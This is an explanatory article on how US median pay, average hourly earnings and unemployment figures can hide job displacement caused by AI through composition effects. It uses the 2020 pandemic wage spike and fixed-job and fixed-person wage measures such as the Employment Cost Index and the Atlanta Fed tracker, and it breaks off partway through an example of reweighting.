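# Why headline wage and employment statistics can mislead about AI displacement

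## What the headline wage and job figures count

AI displacement is the loss of paid work that follows when employers use artificial intelligence for tasks that people used to do. In the United States, people trying to judge its extent tend to start with a few pay and job figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, publishes every month or quarter. The pay figures cover only people who have jobs, so a rise in median pay as AI spreads could mean that workers are earning more, or that lower-paid workers no longer have jobs and have dropped out of the count.

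Recent numbers leave room for either answer. In the second quarter of 2026 the median full-time employee earned $1,251 a week, according to the July edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). That was 4.6 percent more than a year earlier, while consumer prices had gone up by 3.9 percent. But over the same year the number of full-time employees fell from 121.5 million to 120.9 million, and the number aged 16 to 24, who earn the least, fell from about 10.9 million to 10.4 million. Half a million missing young people cannot shift the middle of a line of 121 million very far, so most of the 4.6 percent must have come from somewhere else. The headline figure gives no way of telling how much. (The Bureau also updates its population estimates each January, which can move the counts a little by itself.)

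These figures use two kinds of average. The mean is total pay divided by the number of people or hours. The median is the middle value when everyone is ranked by pay, so half earn more and half earn less. If nine workers earn $400, $500, $600, $700, $800, $900, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,500 a week, their mean pay is about $844 ($7,600 divided by nine), and their median pay is $800, which is what the fifth worker earns. If the top earner's pay doubled, the mean would rise to about $1,011, but the median would stay at $800.

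### Two surveys and six figures

The figures come from two monthly surveys. For the Current Population Survey, or household survey, Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each member aged 16 or over did in one particular week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. They never ask people whether they are unemployed. Software sorts everyone into one of three groups from their answers, by rules that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out:

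- People who did any paid work at all that week are employed. So are people on vacation or sick leave from a job, and people who put in at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business.
- People without a job are unemployed if they could start one and have actively looked in the previous four weeks. Sending off an application counts as looking; reading job advertisements does not. Workers waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they are not looking.
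- Everyone else is outside the labor force, whether retired, studying, raising children or simply tired of applying.

The labor force is made up of the employed and the unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 163.6 million people had jobs, 7.1 million were unemployed and 105.0 million were outside the labor force. The unemployment rate, 4.1 percent, is the unemployed as a share of the 170.7 million people in the labor force. The participation rate, 61.9 percent, is the labor force as a share of the 275.7 million civilians aged 16 and over who are not in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The employment-to-population ratio, 59.3 percent, is the employed as a share of that same population.

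When an unemployed person stops looking for work, the unemployment rate falls because the person is no longer counted among the unemployed or in the labor force, the rate's denominator. Rainey (2026) explained the November fall this way in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The employment-to-population ratio doesn't change, because the person is still in the population and still has no job.

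For the Current Employment Statistics survey, or payroll survey, about 119,000 businesses and government agencies report each month how many people received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th. The resulting payroll count rose by 165,000 in October, the change that news reports call "jobs added." The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* handbook points out that the survey counts jobs, not people, so someone with two employers appears twice. The count excludes farm workers, domestic workers and most of the self-employed. It is also not measured against the size of the population, so it can rise in a month when the share of people with jobs falls, if the population grows fast enough. The Bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* says that a complete picture requires both surveys.

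Employers also supply the data for average hourly earnings, which are total private-sector payroll divided by total hours paid. The October figure was $38.00. Because the average is weighted by hours, a person paid for 40 hours counts twice as much as a person paid for 20. If one employee works 40 hours at $45 and another works 20 hours at $15, their average hourly earnings are $35, although the plain average of the two wages is $30. The measure includes overtime pay but excludes benefits and irregular bonuses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its handbook that the figure reflects shifts between high-paid and low-paid work as well as changes in what individuals earn.

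Median usual weekly earnings come from the household survey. Interviewers ask a quarter of the sample what they usually earn before tax, and the Bureau publishes the median every three months. The October edition of *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) put it at $1,232 for the third quarter, up 1.5 percent from a year earlier, while prices rose 3.5 percent. The median covers only employees who usually work 35 hours or more a week in their main job, so it excludes part-timers and all the self-employed, even those who have incorporated their businesses. That leaves 122.2 million people, about 44 percent of the civilian population aged 16 and over, and the "typical worker" in news stories about this figure is the middle earner in that group.

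| Figure | Survey | Numerator | Denominator | Latest in the October 2026 releases and jobs report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Household | People without a job who are available and looking, or awaiting recall | Labor force (employed plus unemployed) | 4.1% |
| Participation rate | Household | Labor force | Civilian population aged 16 and over, outside institutions | 61.9% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | Household | Everyone with a job | Civilian population aged 16 and over, outside institutions | 59.3% |
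| Payroll count | Payroll | Jobs on nonfarm payrolls | None | +165,000 in the month |
| Average hourly earnings | Payroll | Total private payroll | Total private hours paid | $38.00 |
| Median usual weekly earnings | Household | None: the pay of the middle person | None: the ranking covers full-time employees only | $1,232 (third quarter) |

### How median pay moves when nobody's pay does

A composition effect is a change in an average or median wage that comes from a change in who is working, even if nobody's pay changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2020) illustrated it with a restaurant whose owner pays herself $75,000 a year and each of two servers $27,000, so average earnings are $43,000. If she lays off both servers, average earnings rise to $75,000. Much the same happened across the US in the spring of 2020, when pay figures rose sharply during mass layoffs.

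The restaurant example can have only one outcome, because the low-paid workers are the ones who leave. The example of the nine workers shows the other outcomes. Suppose again that nobody gets a raise or a pay cut.

| Who leaves | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two lowest-paid ($400 and $500) | $800 | $900 | $844 | $957 |
| The two highest-paid ($1,200 and $1,500) | $800 | $700 | $844 | $700 |
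| One from each side ($500 and $1,200) | $800 | $800 | $844 | $843 |

Two jobs are lost in every row, but the median rises 12.5 percent in the top row, falls 12.5 percent in the middle row, and doesn't change in the bottom row. The direction of the error therefore depends on where in the pay distribution people leave. Departures from below the middle push the median up, departures from above push it down, and an even mixture can leave it unchanged while employment falls. The median doesn't depend on how far from the middle a departing worker's pay was. If only the $900 worker or only the $1,500 worker leaves, the median of the remaining eight is $750. The mean does depend on that distance, falling to about $838 if the $900 worker leaves and to about $763 if the $1,500 worker does.

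AI could remove jobs at several levels of pay, which makes its effect on the median wage hard to interpret. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, full-time office and administrative support workers had median earnings of $1,011 a week in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an overall median of $1,232. Job losses in that group would tend to raise the national median, making conditions look better than they were. In professional and related occupations the median was $1,594, so job losses there would tend to lower the national median, which could look like a general fall in pay. If both groups shrank together, the median might barely change.

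The Bureau warns that overall median weekly earnings can fall even when the medians for workers under 25 and for those 25 and over both rise, if the younger group becomes a much larger share of the total. Conversely, if the number of young people in full-time work falls enough, the overall median can rise while median pay falls in both age groups.

The median wage can also rise without layoffs if a firm stops hiring beginners. Suppose the two workers earning $400 and $500 leave to go back to college, and the firm would normally replace them with two beginners at the same pay. If it does, the median stays at $800. If it doesn't, the median rises to $900, just as it would if the firm had dismissed the two workers. But here the comparison is with the workforce the firm would otherwise have had, which surveys cannot observe.

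Low-paid new hires ordinarily hold down growth in average wages. Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, followed individuals in the household survey over 12-month spans and separated the pay changes of people who were working at both the start and the end from the effect of people entering and leaving work. Over the two decades or so before the pandemic, entries and exits took an average of 0.77 percentage points off yearly growth in average hourly earnings, because people tend to start work on low pay and retire on high pay. So if employers stopped hiring beginners, part of this drag would disappear, and average wages would grow faster without anyone getting a bigger raise.

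### Three kinds of harm

AI can cause a worker to lose a job, fail to get one, or keep working for lower pay. An indicator that detects one of these effects may miss the others.

Job loss is the easiest form of displacement to see. Each lost job lowers the payroll count and the employment-to-population ratio unless hiring elsewhere offsets it. The household survey also asks unemployed people why they are unemployed. In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.2 million unemployed people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, but that number includes only people who were still looking for work or expecting recall. Another 6.0 million people outside the labor force wanted a job. The Bureau classed 448,000 of them as discouraged, meaning they had looked for work within the past year but had stopped because they believed there was none for them.

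When an employer decides not to hire, no dismissal is recorded. Some of the people affected are counted in the unemployment figures, which in October included 778,000 new entrants to the labor force. A graduate who stays on for another degree because nobody is hiring, and does not look for work in the meantime, is not counted as unemployed. Weekly claims for unemployment insurance, often used as an early warning of layoffs, also leave out most people who have never worked, because they generally do not qualify for benefits.

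Lower pay does not change the headcounts, because the worker is still employed. Average hourly earnings will reflect it for the jobs they cover, but the median is less dependable. If the $500 worker's pay falls to $450, the median stays at $800. If that worker's hours fall below 35 a week, the median no longer includes the worker and rises slightly. In October, 4.8 million people were working part time because their hours had gone down or they could not find full-time work, 339,000 more than in September. A designer who loses a staff job and freelances at half the income still counts as employed in the household survey, but neither pay figure includes the freelance income.

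These harms can also hide one another. If the two lowest-paid of the nine workers lose their jobs and the other seven take a 5 percent pay cut, the new median is 95 percent of $900, or $855. All nine are worse off, but median pay has risen by almost 7 percent. The median would fall below its original $800 only if the seven lost more than 11 percent of their pay.

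## Splitting a wage rise into raises and departures: the 2020 spike

The median wage of the nine workers rose even though all nine became worse off, and no one could tell why from the median alone. To separate raises from departures, a researcher needs to know whether the same people had jobs, and what they earned, at two dates.

The household survey can be used to separate raises from changes in who earns a wage. Interviewers contact each household for four months in a row, stop for eight months, and return for four more. They ask about earnings only in the last month of each four-month period, so anyone who is an employee both times reports their pay twice, a year apart. Matching the two interviews sorts everyone who had a wage at either date into continuing workers (a wage at both interviews), leavers (a wage only at the first) and joiners (a wage only at the second). The raise component,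 or intensive margin, is the part of wage growth that comes from changes in continuing workers' pay. The entry-and-exit component, or extensive margin, is the part that comes from leavers and joiners.

### Splitting a mean

Take the nine workers again, with their mean pay of $844 a week. Suppose that over a year the $400 and $500 workers leave, one person joins at $450, and the other seven each get a 2 percent raise. The mean for the eight people now working is about $911. It has risen by 7.8 percent, although nobody got a raise of more than 2 percent. The $66 increase splits up as follows:

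| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raises | Continuing workers' mean pay goes from $957 to $976 | +$19 |
| Leavers | 2/9 of the old workforce × $507, the amount by which leavers' mean pay ($450) fell short of continuing workers' ($957) | +$113 |
| Joiner | 1/8 of the new workforce × $526, the amount by which the joiner's pay ($450) falls short of continuing workers' ($976) | −$66 |
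| Total | | +$66 |

The same calculation works for any workforce. Leavers raise the mean if they earned less than the people who stayed, and joiners lower it if they earn less than the people they join. The effect grows with the number of people who leave or join and with the pay gap. The split accounts for the whole change in the mean, because a workforce's mean is always the average of its groups' means, weighted by their size.

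Average hourly earnings need one more term, since people who work longer hours count for more in them. Cline, Rich and Tracy (2026), in *How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?*, derived an exact formula for that case, in which shifts in hours between high-paid and low-paid continuing workers also count as composition. (They find composition effects smaller than earlier researchers did.)

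### Splitting a median

A median can't be split this way. If the workers earning $400, $500 and $1,500 form one group and the other six form another, the group means are $800 and $867, and their weighted average is $844, the mean for all nine. The group medians are $500 and $850, and their weighted average is $733, but the median for all nine is $800.

Unlike medians, headcounts can be added across groups. The number of workers earning less than $800 is the number in one group plus the number in the other. Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Intensive and Extensive Margins of Real Wage Adjustment*, use this to split a change in the median wage between groups. They count how many people in each group earn less than a given wage at each date, calculate how much each group contributed to the change in that count, and then convert those contributions into dollars.

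Suppose 1,000 people work full time at the start of a year. During the year, 100 leave and 100 others join, so there are still 1,000 at the end, 900 of them continuing workers. The median wage at the start is $1,000, so 500 people earn less than that.

| Group | Under $1,000 at the start | Under $1,000 at the end | Effect on the share under $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 continuing workers | 430 | 400 | −3 points |
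| 100 leavers | 70 | | −2 points |
| 100 joiners | | 80 | +3 points |
| Whole workforce | 500 | 480 | −2 points |

Raises took 30 continuing workers past $1,000, which in a workforce of 1,000 adds 3 percentage points to the share earning more than that. The median would not have moved if 50 leavers had come from each side of it, but 70 came from below, and the extra 20 add 2 points. Of the joiners, 80 earn less than $1,000, which is 30 more than an even split and subtracts 3 points.

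At the end of the year only 480 people earn less than $1,000, so the median has risen to the wage with 500 people below it. The size of the rise depends on how tightly pay is bunched around the middle. If each $10 band above $1,000 contains 10 people, the new median is $1,020, and one percentage point of the workforce corresponds to $10. The $20 rise then consists of $30 from raises, plus $20 from leavers, minus $30 from joiners. Because the same conversion applies to every group, each group's share of the shift in the distribution is also its share of the change in the median.

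Daly and Hobijn count at both the old median and the new one and add the results, because they see no reason to prefer either. If more people leave than join, the formula has another term for the change in the weight of continuing workers, and they assign that term to entry and exit. They also adjust earnings for inflation and measure changes in percent.

Their groups are finer than the three above. They divide continuing workers into those who kept the same job and those who changed jobs, inferring a change when someone reports a different industry or occupation. They divide leavers and joiners by what they were doing at the other interview. A full-time employee who goes part-time or becomes self-employed is a leaver here. These are the averages for 1980 to early 2015:

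| Status at the other interview | Leavers, share of full-time workers | Leavers who had earned below the median | Joiners, share of full-time workers | Joiners earning below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time or self-employed | 3.9% | 76.5% | 5.1% | 80.7% |
| Unemployed | 2.6% | 63.9% | 2.6% | 72.5% |
| Outside the labor force | 4.3% | 65.3% | 3.2% | 80.1% |

Most people who leave full-time work earned less than the median, and an even larger share of those who join earn less than it. Applying the calculation for the 1,000 workers to these averages, we can roughly estimate that leavers in a typical year shift the workforce by about 2 points in the direction that raises the median, and joiners shift it back by about 3. Together, entry and exit therefore hold the median down in normal times, much as Howard and colleagues found for average hourly earnings.

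Matching loses anyone who moves house, because interviewers return to the address rather than follow the person. People who lose their jobs may be more likely to move. Earlier research that Daly and Hobijn cite found that the resulting errors were modest, but a later study suggests they could be larger.

### Pay and job losses in the spring of 2020

In the second quarter of 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions had shut much of the US economy, the median full-time employee earned $1,002 a week, up 10.4 percent from $908 a year earlier. Consumer prices had risen only 0.4 percent. The wage increase was the largest in the four decades of the series, as Bloomberg's *Greatest Increase Ever in U.S. Wages Is Actually Horrible News* pointed out. Over the same year, the number of full-time employees fell from 117.6 million to 104.5 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage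 and Salary Workers Second Quarter 2020* (2020) warned on its first page that the unusual rise reflected heavier job losses among lower-paid workers.

Breaking the figure down by age and sex would not have exposed the problem. In the Bureau's tables, the median rose 8.3 percent for men aged 25 and over and 11.8 percent for women of that age. For those under 25, it rose 6.5 percent among men and 13.8 percent among women. Each group had presumably lost lower-paid members, so the rise in its median overstated the raises workers received.

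The San Francisco Fed exposed the effect of departures by comparing growth in the published median wage with growth in the median for people who had worked full time throughout the year. Between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, the published growth rate rose by 6.4 percentage points, from 4.0 percent to 10.4 percent, while the rate for these continuing workers fell by 2.4 points, from roughly 5 percent to roughly 2.5 percent. Before the pandemic, continuing workers' pay had been growing about a point faster than the published median, which fits the usual drag from entry and exit. Two quarters later, it was growing almost 8 points more slowly.

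The gap between these two growth rates only approximates the entry-and-exit component that Daly and Hobijn define, because continuing workers have their own median, at a different point in the pay distribution. But a swing of almost 9 points in half a year is far too large for that difference to matter much. Howard and colleagues did the full split for average hourly earnings, using household survey data. Growth in their version of the measure jumped by 7 points between the same two quarters, and the composition term accounted for 5.3 of those points. People who had lost their jobs by 2020 had earned an average of $18.18 an hour in 2019, compared with $23.46 for those still working.

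By the San Francisco Fed's count, about 7 percent of full-time workers in ordinary times have no job a year later, with about 2 percent unemployed and 5 percent outside the labor force. The total was 11 percent in August 2009, the worst point of the Great Recession, and 17 percent in May 2020. About half of the people who left employment in the months after the pandemic began had been in the lowest-paid quarter of full-time workers, and only about a third had been in the top half.

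Of the 17 percent, 9 were unemployed and 8 were outside the labor force, so the unemployment rate left out nearly half of them. *Labor Markets During the Covid-19 Crisis* (2020), which used a large repeated survey of households, estimated that 20 million jobs had been lost by April 8. Many of the people who lost them were not looking for work. In that survey, labor force participation had fallen by 7 percentage points, while the unemployment rate had risen by only about 2. The official unemployment rate still rose to 14.8 percent that April, partly because it includes workers awaiting recall. If employers had told the same people that their jobs were gone for good, and those people had not looked for others, the official rate would have risen much less.

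### Evidence from payrolls and from a fixed set of jobs

People answering a survey can misremember their pay, and surveys were hard to conduct in 2020. Payroll records avoid both problems. For *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession* (2020), Cajner, Crane and colleagues used payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for about 26 million American workers. They sorted workers into fifths by hourly base pay in early February and tracked how many in each fifth still received a paycheck.

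By late April, employment had fallen 37 percent among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, who earned less than $13.50 an hour, and nearly 10 percent among the best-paid fifth, who earned more than $32.45. The average base wage of everyone still working rose by almost 6 percent between mid-February and mid-May. Cajner and colleagues calculated each person's pay change from one pay period to the next, using only people present in both, and linked the averages into a continuous series. That series hardly moved, so the rise in the average wage came from the change in who was on the payroll.

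Even a flat line was a bad result, since some workers would normally have had their annual raise in those months. Among firms that usually review pay between March and June, the share of employees whose pay was frozen rose from 36 percent in 2019 to 58 percent in 2020. Of all job-stayers (people with the same firm in both March and June), 6.2 percent took a cut in base pay, compared with 1.6 percent the year before. Scaled up to all private employment, that 6.2 percent is almost 7 million people. In the best-paid fifth, 13.4 percent took a cut. Average pay was therefore rising while low earners were losing their jobs and an unusual number of high earners were taking pay cuts, as in the example of the nine workers.

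Closures of restaurants and shops, where pay is low, explain only a small part of why low-paid workers lost more jobs. When Cajner and colleagues compared workers in the same industry and in firms of similar size, the gap in job loss between the lowest-paid and best-paid fifths shrank by only about 12 percent. In every industry, pay for the same workers followed over time rose much less than average pay or even fell. A wage measure that held only the mix of industries constant would therefore have kept much of the distortion.

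In *Wages grew in 2020 because the bottom fell out*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Gould and Kandra (2021) counted the jobs at each level of pay. They compared all of 2020 with all of 2019. The median hourly wage rose 6.9 percent after inflation between the two years.

| Position in the 2019 pay distribution | Net change in jobs, 2019 to 2020 | Share of 2019 workers still employed in 2020 |
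|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter (up to $13.67 an hour) | −7.9 million | 72.9% |
| Second quarter | −3.3 million | 83.3% |
| Third quarter | +0.6 million | 89.3% |
| Highest quarter | +1.0 million | 91.2% |

The country lost a net 9.6 million jobs, and the lowest-paid quarter lost 7.9 million. Because the pay bands are fixed, a raise from $13 to $14 an hour counts as a job lost in the lowest quarter and a job gained in the second, even though nobody has been out of work. The right-hand column avoids this problem by following individuals. It probably understates the losses, since Gould and Kandra suspect that people who had lost their jobs were less likely to answer the second interview.

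The Employment Cost Index, which tracks pay for a fixed set of jobs, did not spike. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private-sector wages and salaries on this measure grew 3.0 percent in the year to December 2019 and 3.3 percent in the year to March 2020. The rate then slowed to 2.9 percent in June and 2.7 percent in September. This slight slowdown was roughly accurate for people who still had jobs, but the index did not show that millions had lost theirs.

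### The reversal in 2021

As low-paid workers returned to their jobs, they pulled the median down again. Year-over-year growth slowed to 8.2 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' third-quarter edition (2020) and 5.1 percent in its fourth-quarter edition (2021). In the second quarter of 2021 the median was $990, 1.2 percent less than a year earlier, while prices had risen 4.8 percent and the number of full-time employees had recovered by 9 million. *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Second Quarter 2021* (2021) attributed downward pressure on the median to the rebound in lower-paid employment. In the seasonally adjusted series that DBnomics reproduces, the median did not regain its spring 2020 level of $1,008 until the last quarter of 2021.

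Headline wage growth was therefore misleading, looking best when the labor market was at its worst and turning negative during the recovery. Rouse and Gimbel, of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, had warned in the spring of 2021 that the decline was coming. In their example, three workers earn $10, $20 and $60 an hour, an average of $30. If the $10 worker is laid off, the average rises to $40. When that worker returns a year later, the average falls back to $30, a 25 percent drop even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

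In this example, the return of a low-paid worker is a composition effect. The size of the recorded fall also reflects a base effect, in which growth looks low because the figure a year earlier was abnormally high. Average hourly earnings were $30.07 in April 2020 and $29.96 in March 2021, so Rouse and Gimbel thought annual growth might turn negative as early as April 2021. It stayed slightly positive, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics put earnings that month at $30.17.

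Comparing with an earlier, more normal year is a rough way to correct for a base effect. Between the second quarters of 2019 and 2021, the median rose from $908 to $990, about 4.4 percent a year. Even that figure slightly overstates raises, because there were still 4 million fewer full-time employees than in 2019.

### Ordinary years and slow losses

Entry and exit have seldom mattered as much as they did in 2020. In a paper covering 1980 to 2019, Daly and Hobijn attribute only 10.4 percent of the variance in real median wage growth to entry and exit, and the other 89.6 percent to pay changes among continuing workers. (The match with the 10.4 percent wage rise of 2020 is a coincidence. The same estimate appears in Daly and Hobijn (2016), where the data stop in early 2015, and an updated table in the later paper gives 12.0 percent.) On this evidence, most of the variation in median wage growth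 reflects actual changes in people's pay, and composition is usually not the main explanation for a surprising figure.

A component that contributes little to the variance of wage growth across all years can still mislead in a downturn. Daly and Hobijn find that each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with raises that are weaker by 0.216 points. Entry and exit add back 0.092 points, because fewer low-paid people are joining and more are leaving. That cancels over 40 percent of the fall, and the remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The San Francisco Fed's *What's Up with Wage Growth?* (2016) makes the same point about aggregate figures in general, since they combine two components that move differently over the business cycle. *Composition and Aggregate Real Wage Growth* (Daly and Hobijn, 2017) concludes that changes in who is working largely explain why wages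 appear to react so little to recessions.

Over the long run, moves between full-time work and part-time work or self-employment contributed most to the entry-and-exit component, more than moves into and out of unemployment. This matters for AI because an employer who needs less of someone's work may cut the person's hours or offer a freelance contract instead of announcing a layoff.

The effect of departures on wages was easy to see in 2020 because job losses were huge, fast and heavily concentrated among the low-paid. The effect was less clear even in the Great Recession. Daly and Hobijn found that entry and exit pushed the median up then, for the first time in their data. But Gould and Kandra looked at job losses by level of pay between 2007 and 2010 and found no clear pattern across most of the distribution.

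A rough calculation suggests how little a slower loss of jobs would move median pay. In Gould and Kandra's figures for 2019, the worker 40 percent of the way up the hourly pay distribution earned $16.91 and the worker 60 percent of the way up earned $23.23. Near the middle, then, pay rises by about 1.6 percent for each percentage point up the distribution. To check this conversion against 2020, suppose the whole 11 percent fall in full-time employment had come from below the median. The share of remaining workers under the old median would have dropped by about 6 points, which would have raised median pay by about 10 percent. The actual gap was almost 8 percentage points, so the conversion is crude but in the right range.

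Suppose that AI leads employers to eliminate 600,000 full-time jobs a year out of 120 million, all of them paying less than the median, and that nobody else's pay or employment changes. The share of workers under the old median falls by a quarter of a point a year, and the median rises by about 0.4 percent. In the series that DBnomics reproduces, annual growth in the median dropped from 5.4 percent in the last quarter of 2023 to 3.5 percent in the first quarter of 2024, so an extra 0.4 points would not be noticeable. After five years, 3 million jobs would be gone and the median would be about 2 percent higher than it would have been without the cuts.

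Other slow changes are large enough to hide an effect of this size. The normal flow of people into and out of work shifts the distribution by about a point a year in the opposite direction, four times as much. Daly and Hobijn (2016) noted that baby-boom retirements were adding to that shift, because retiring boomers earn more than most people who leave the labor force. A modest change in the pace of retirement could therefore cancel the effect of the lost jobs or produce a similar one.

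A slow loss of jobs may also involve few departures. If employers stop hiring beginners, a researcher who compares the same people a year apart will find continuing workers doing as well as ever, and the only sign will be a shortage of low-paid joiners. Something similar happened in the Great Recession, when entry into full-time work almost stopped and, by Daly and Hobijn's account, helped push up the median. In that case, mass layoffs had already made it obvious that something was wrong.

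In 2021 the low-paid workers came back and the median fell, which confirmed that their departure had pushed it up. Jobs that AI has replaced might not come back. Suppose a single wave of such losses pushed the median up and then stopped. A year later, the workers who lost their jobs would be missing from both of the dates being compared. Growth in the median would return to normal without a dip, and the median would stay too high for as long as those workers were out of a job.

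## Choosing a wage measure that holds the workforce constant

Median pay was a poor guide in 2020 because the mix of people working changed during the year. Statisticians adjust for this by holding some aspect of the workforce constant. The choice of what to hold constant matters because each adjusted measure removes a different part of the composition effect and leaves out different workers.

### The same jobs

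The Employment Cost Index, which barely moved in the spring of 2020, holds jobs constant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), the sample covers about 28,000 jobs at 6,600 private establishments and 7,300 jobs at 1,400 state and local government establishments. The Bureau combines the pay for these jobs using fixed employment weights, so each industry and occupation keeps the share of employment it had in an earlier period, however many people work in it now.

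Suppose an economy has 100 clerks earning $20 an hour and 100 engineers earning $60, all working the same hours, so average hourly earnings are $40. Employers then cut 50 clerks, and nobody's pay changes. Average hourly earnings rise 17 percent, to $46.67. The Employment Cost Index doesn't change, because it still counts 100 clerks and 100 engineers. Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) gives this adjustment for the mix of jobs as one reason policymakers regard the index as one of the better measures of slack in the labor market.

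The index does not hold the people in each job constant. If an employer replaces ten experienced clerks with ten lower-paid beginners, the average pay of its clerks falls, and the index can fall too. If it instead lets its lowest-paid clerks leave and hires nobody, the average rises. A freeze on hiring beginners could therefore still push the index up a little.

Fixed weights can also hide workers' losses. An accountant who loses her job and becomes a delivery driver takes a large pay cut, but the index tracks only what accountants and drivers earn, and neither figure has to change. An occupation that loses half its jobs also keeps the same weight until the Bureau updates the weights, which it does from time to time. The next set is due to take effect in the December 2026 figures.

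### The same people

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) holds people constant instead, by comparing the same people's pay in two household survey interviews a year apart. These paired interviews also allow researchers to separate raises from departures. The bank's staff convert each person's pay to an hourly wage, calculate the percentage change over the 12 months, and take the median of those changes. They then average that median with the medians for the previous two months. About 2,000 people a month have usable pay figures from both interviews.

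The median change in pay is different from the change in median pay. If three workers earning $10, $20 and $60 an hour get raises of 10, 0 and 5 percent, the median raise is 5 percent, but the median wage is still $20.

The tracker excludes anyone who had no wage at one of the two interviews, anyone who moved house in between, the self-employed and farm workers. It also excludes the highest earners, because the Census Bureau caps the pay figures it releases and someone above the cap in both years would appear to have had no raise. The Atlanta Fed acknowledges that the people who remain are slightly older, more educated and more likely to be in professional jobs than employees in general, because such people are more likely to have worked in both years. Falling response rates are another problem. The sample in the last two months of 2025 was 10 percent smaller than in September.

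The Atlanta Fed also reports separate figures for people who changed jobs and people who did not. Its definition of a job change is loose because the household survey doesn't track employers over a whole year. People count as having changed jobs if they are in a different occupation or industry from a year ago, or if they changed employer or duties in the past three months. Someone who moved to a rival firm six months ago to do the same work therefore counts as having stayed.

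Payroll records can identify job-stayers in the strict sense, because they show whether the same firm paid the same person at both dates. They also cover far more people and include workers who have moved house. ADP, the payroll company whose records Cajner and colleagues used for 2020, publishes a monthly figure for job-stayers. But a job-stayer series omits everyone who changed employer or stopped working, including the entire staff of any firm that closes.

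Leaving out people who change jobs matters because their pay responds more to the economy than the pay of people who stay with their employer. Cline and colleagues found that job-changers' pay grew by an average of 12.8 percent a year from 1984 to 2022, compared with 7.2 percent for job-stayers. (These are means, and a minority of very large raises pulls them well above the medians.) From 1990 to 2013, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with pay growth about 1.1 points lower for job-changers and 0.5 points lower for job-stayers, though the latter estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. If AI sharply reduced outside offers, workers who could no longer move to better-paid jobs would lose those gains, while job-stayers' pay might change little.

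### Readings for 2026

| Measure | Period | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | October 2026 | 3.1% |
| Employment Cost Index, private-sector wages and salaries | September 2026 | 3.1% |
| Wage Growth Tracker, everyone | August 2026 | 4.1% |
| Wage Growth Tracker, people who did not change jobs | August 2026 | 3.6% |

The average hourly earnings figure comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Wage Growth Reaches 3.1% as October CPI Rises 0.4%* (2026). Gould reports in *A weakening labor market* that growth slowed again in November.

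Average hourly earnings and the Employment Cost Index agree closely. After inflation, average hourly earnings fell 0.7 percent in the year to September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, 2026), and private-sector wages in the index fell 0.6 percent. If employment had been shifting quickly from low-paid to high-paid occupations, average hourly earnings would have grown noticeably faster than the index. So there is no sign in 2026 that AI, or anything else, is inflating average pay through such a shift. The comparison cannot rule out a change in who works within each occupation, such as a shortage of beginners.

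The tracker normally shows faster growth than the average wage does because it leaves out the low-paid joiners and well-paid retirees who ordinarily hold down growth in the average, and because it gives low earners' raises as much weight as high earners' raises.

Comparing measures can also help explain a change in the headline figure. Growth in average hourly earnings slowed from 3.8 percent in September 2025 to about 3.0 percent a year later, even though most other evidence pointed to a stronger job market. Berger (2026), in *“Q3” Employment Cost Index (Preview)*, called this a mystery and noted that average hourly earnings understate wage growth when hiring is concentrated in low-paying jobs. The index, released four days later, showed growth of 3.1 percent, so such hiring can explain little of the slowdown. But among people who did not change jobs, wage growth on the Atlanta Fed's measure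 hardly slowed, from 3.7 percent in August 2025 (FRED, *3-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Median Hourly Wage Growth*, 2026) to 3.6 percent a year later. One possible reason is that raises shrank mainly among high earners, whom the Atlanta Fed's measure partly excludes and who carry the most weight in the other two measures.

The index also helps interpret the change in median weekly earnings growth, which fell from 4.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.5 percent in the third quarter. In the index, wages and salaries for all civilian workers rose 3.2 percent in the year to June and 3.1 percent in the year to September. Typical raises were therefore probably close to 3 percent throughout, and much of the swing in the median was probably sampling noise.

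### The same mix of workers

When a survey doesn't follow individuals, researchers can hold the mix of workers constant by reweighting. They choose a base year, sort workers by traits such as age, education and occupation, and then count each current worker more or less heavily so that every group has the same share as in the base year:

weight = the group's share of workers in the base year ÷ its share now

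DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973–1992*, made the method standard for studying wages. When many traits are used, some combinations describe hardly anyone, so they estimated the weights with a statistical model that predicts which year a worker belongs to from the worker's traits. The same weights can adjust a median, a mean or any other feature of the pay distribution.

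Suppose 100 people have jobs. Forty have no degree and earn $600 a week, and 60 have degrees and earn $1,200. The mean wage is $960. A year later, 20 of the people without degrees have lost their jobs, and nobody else's pay has changed.

| | Share in base year | Share now | Weight | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | $600 |
| Graduate | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | $1,200 |

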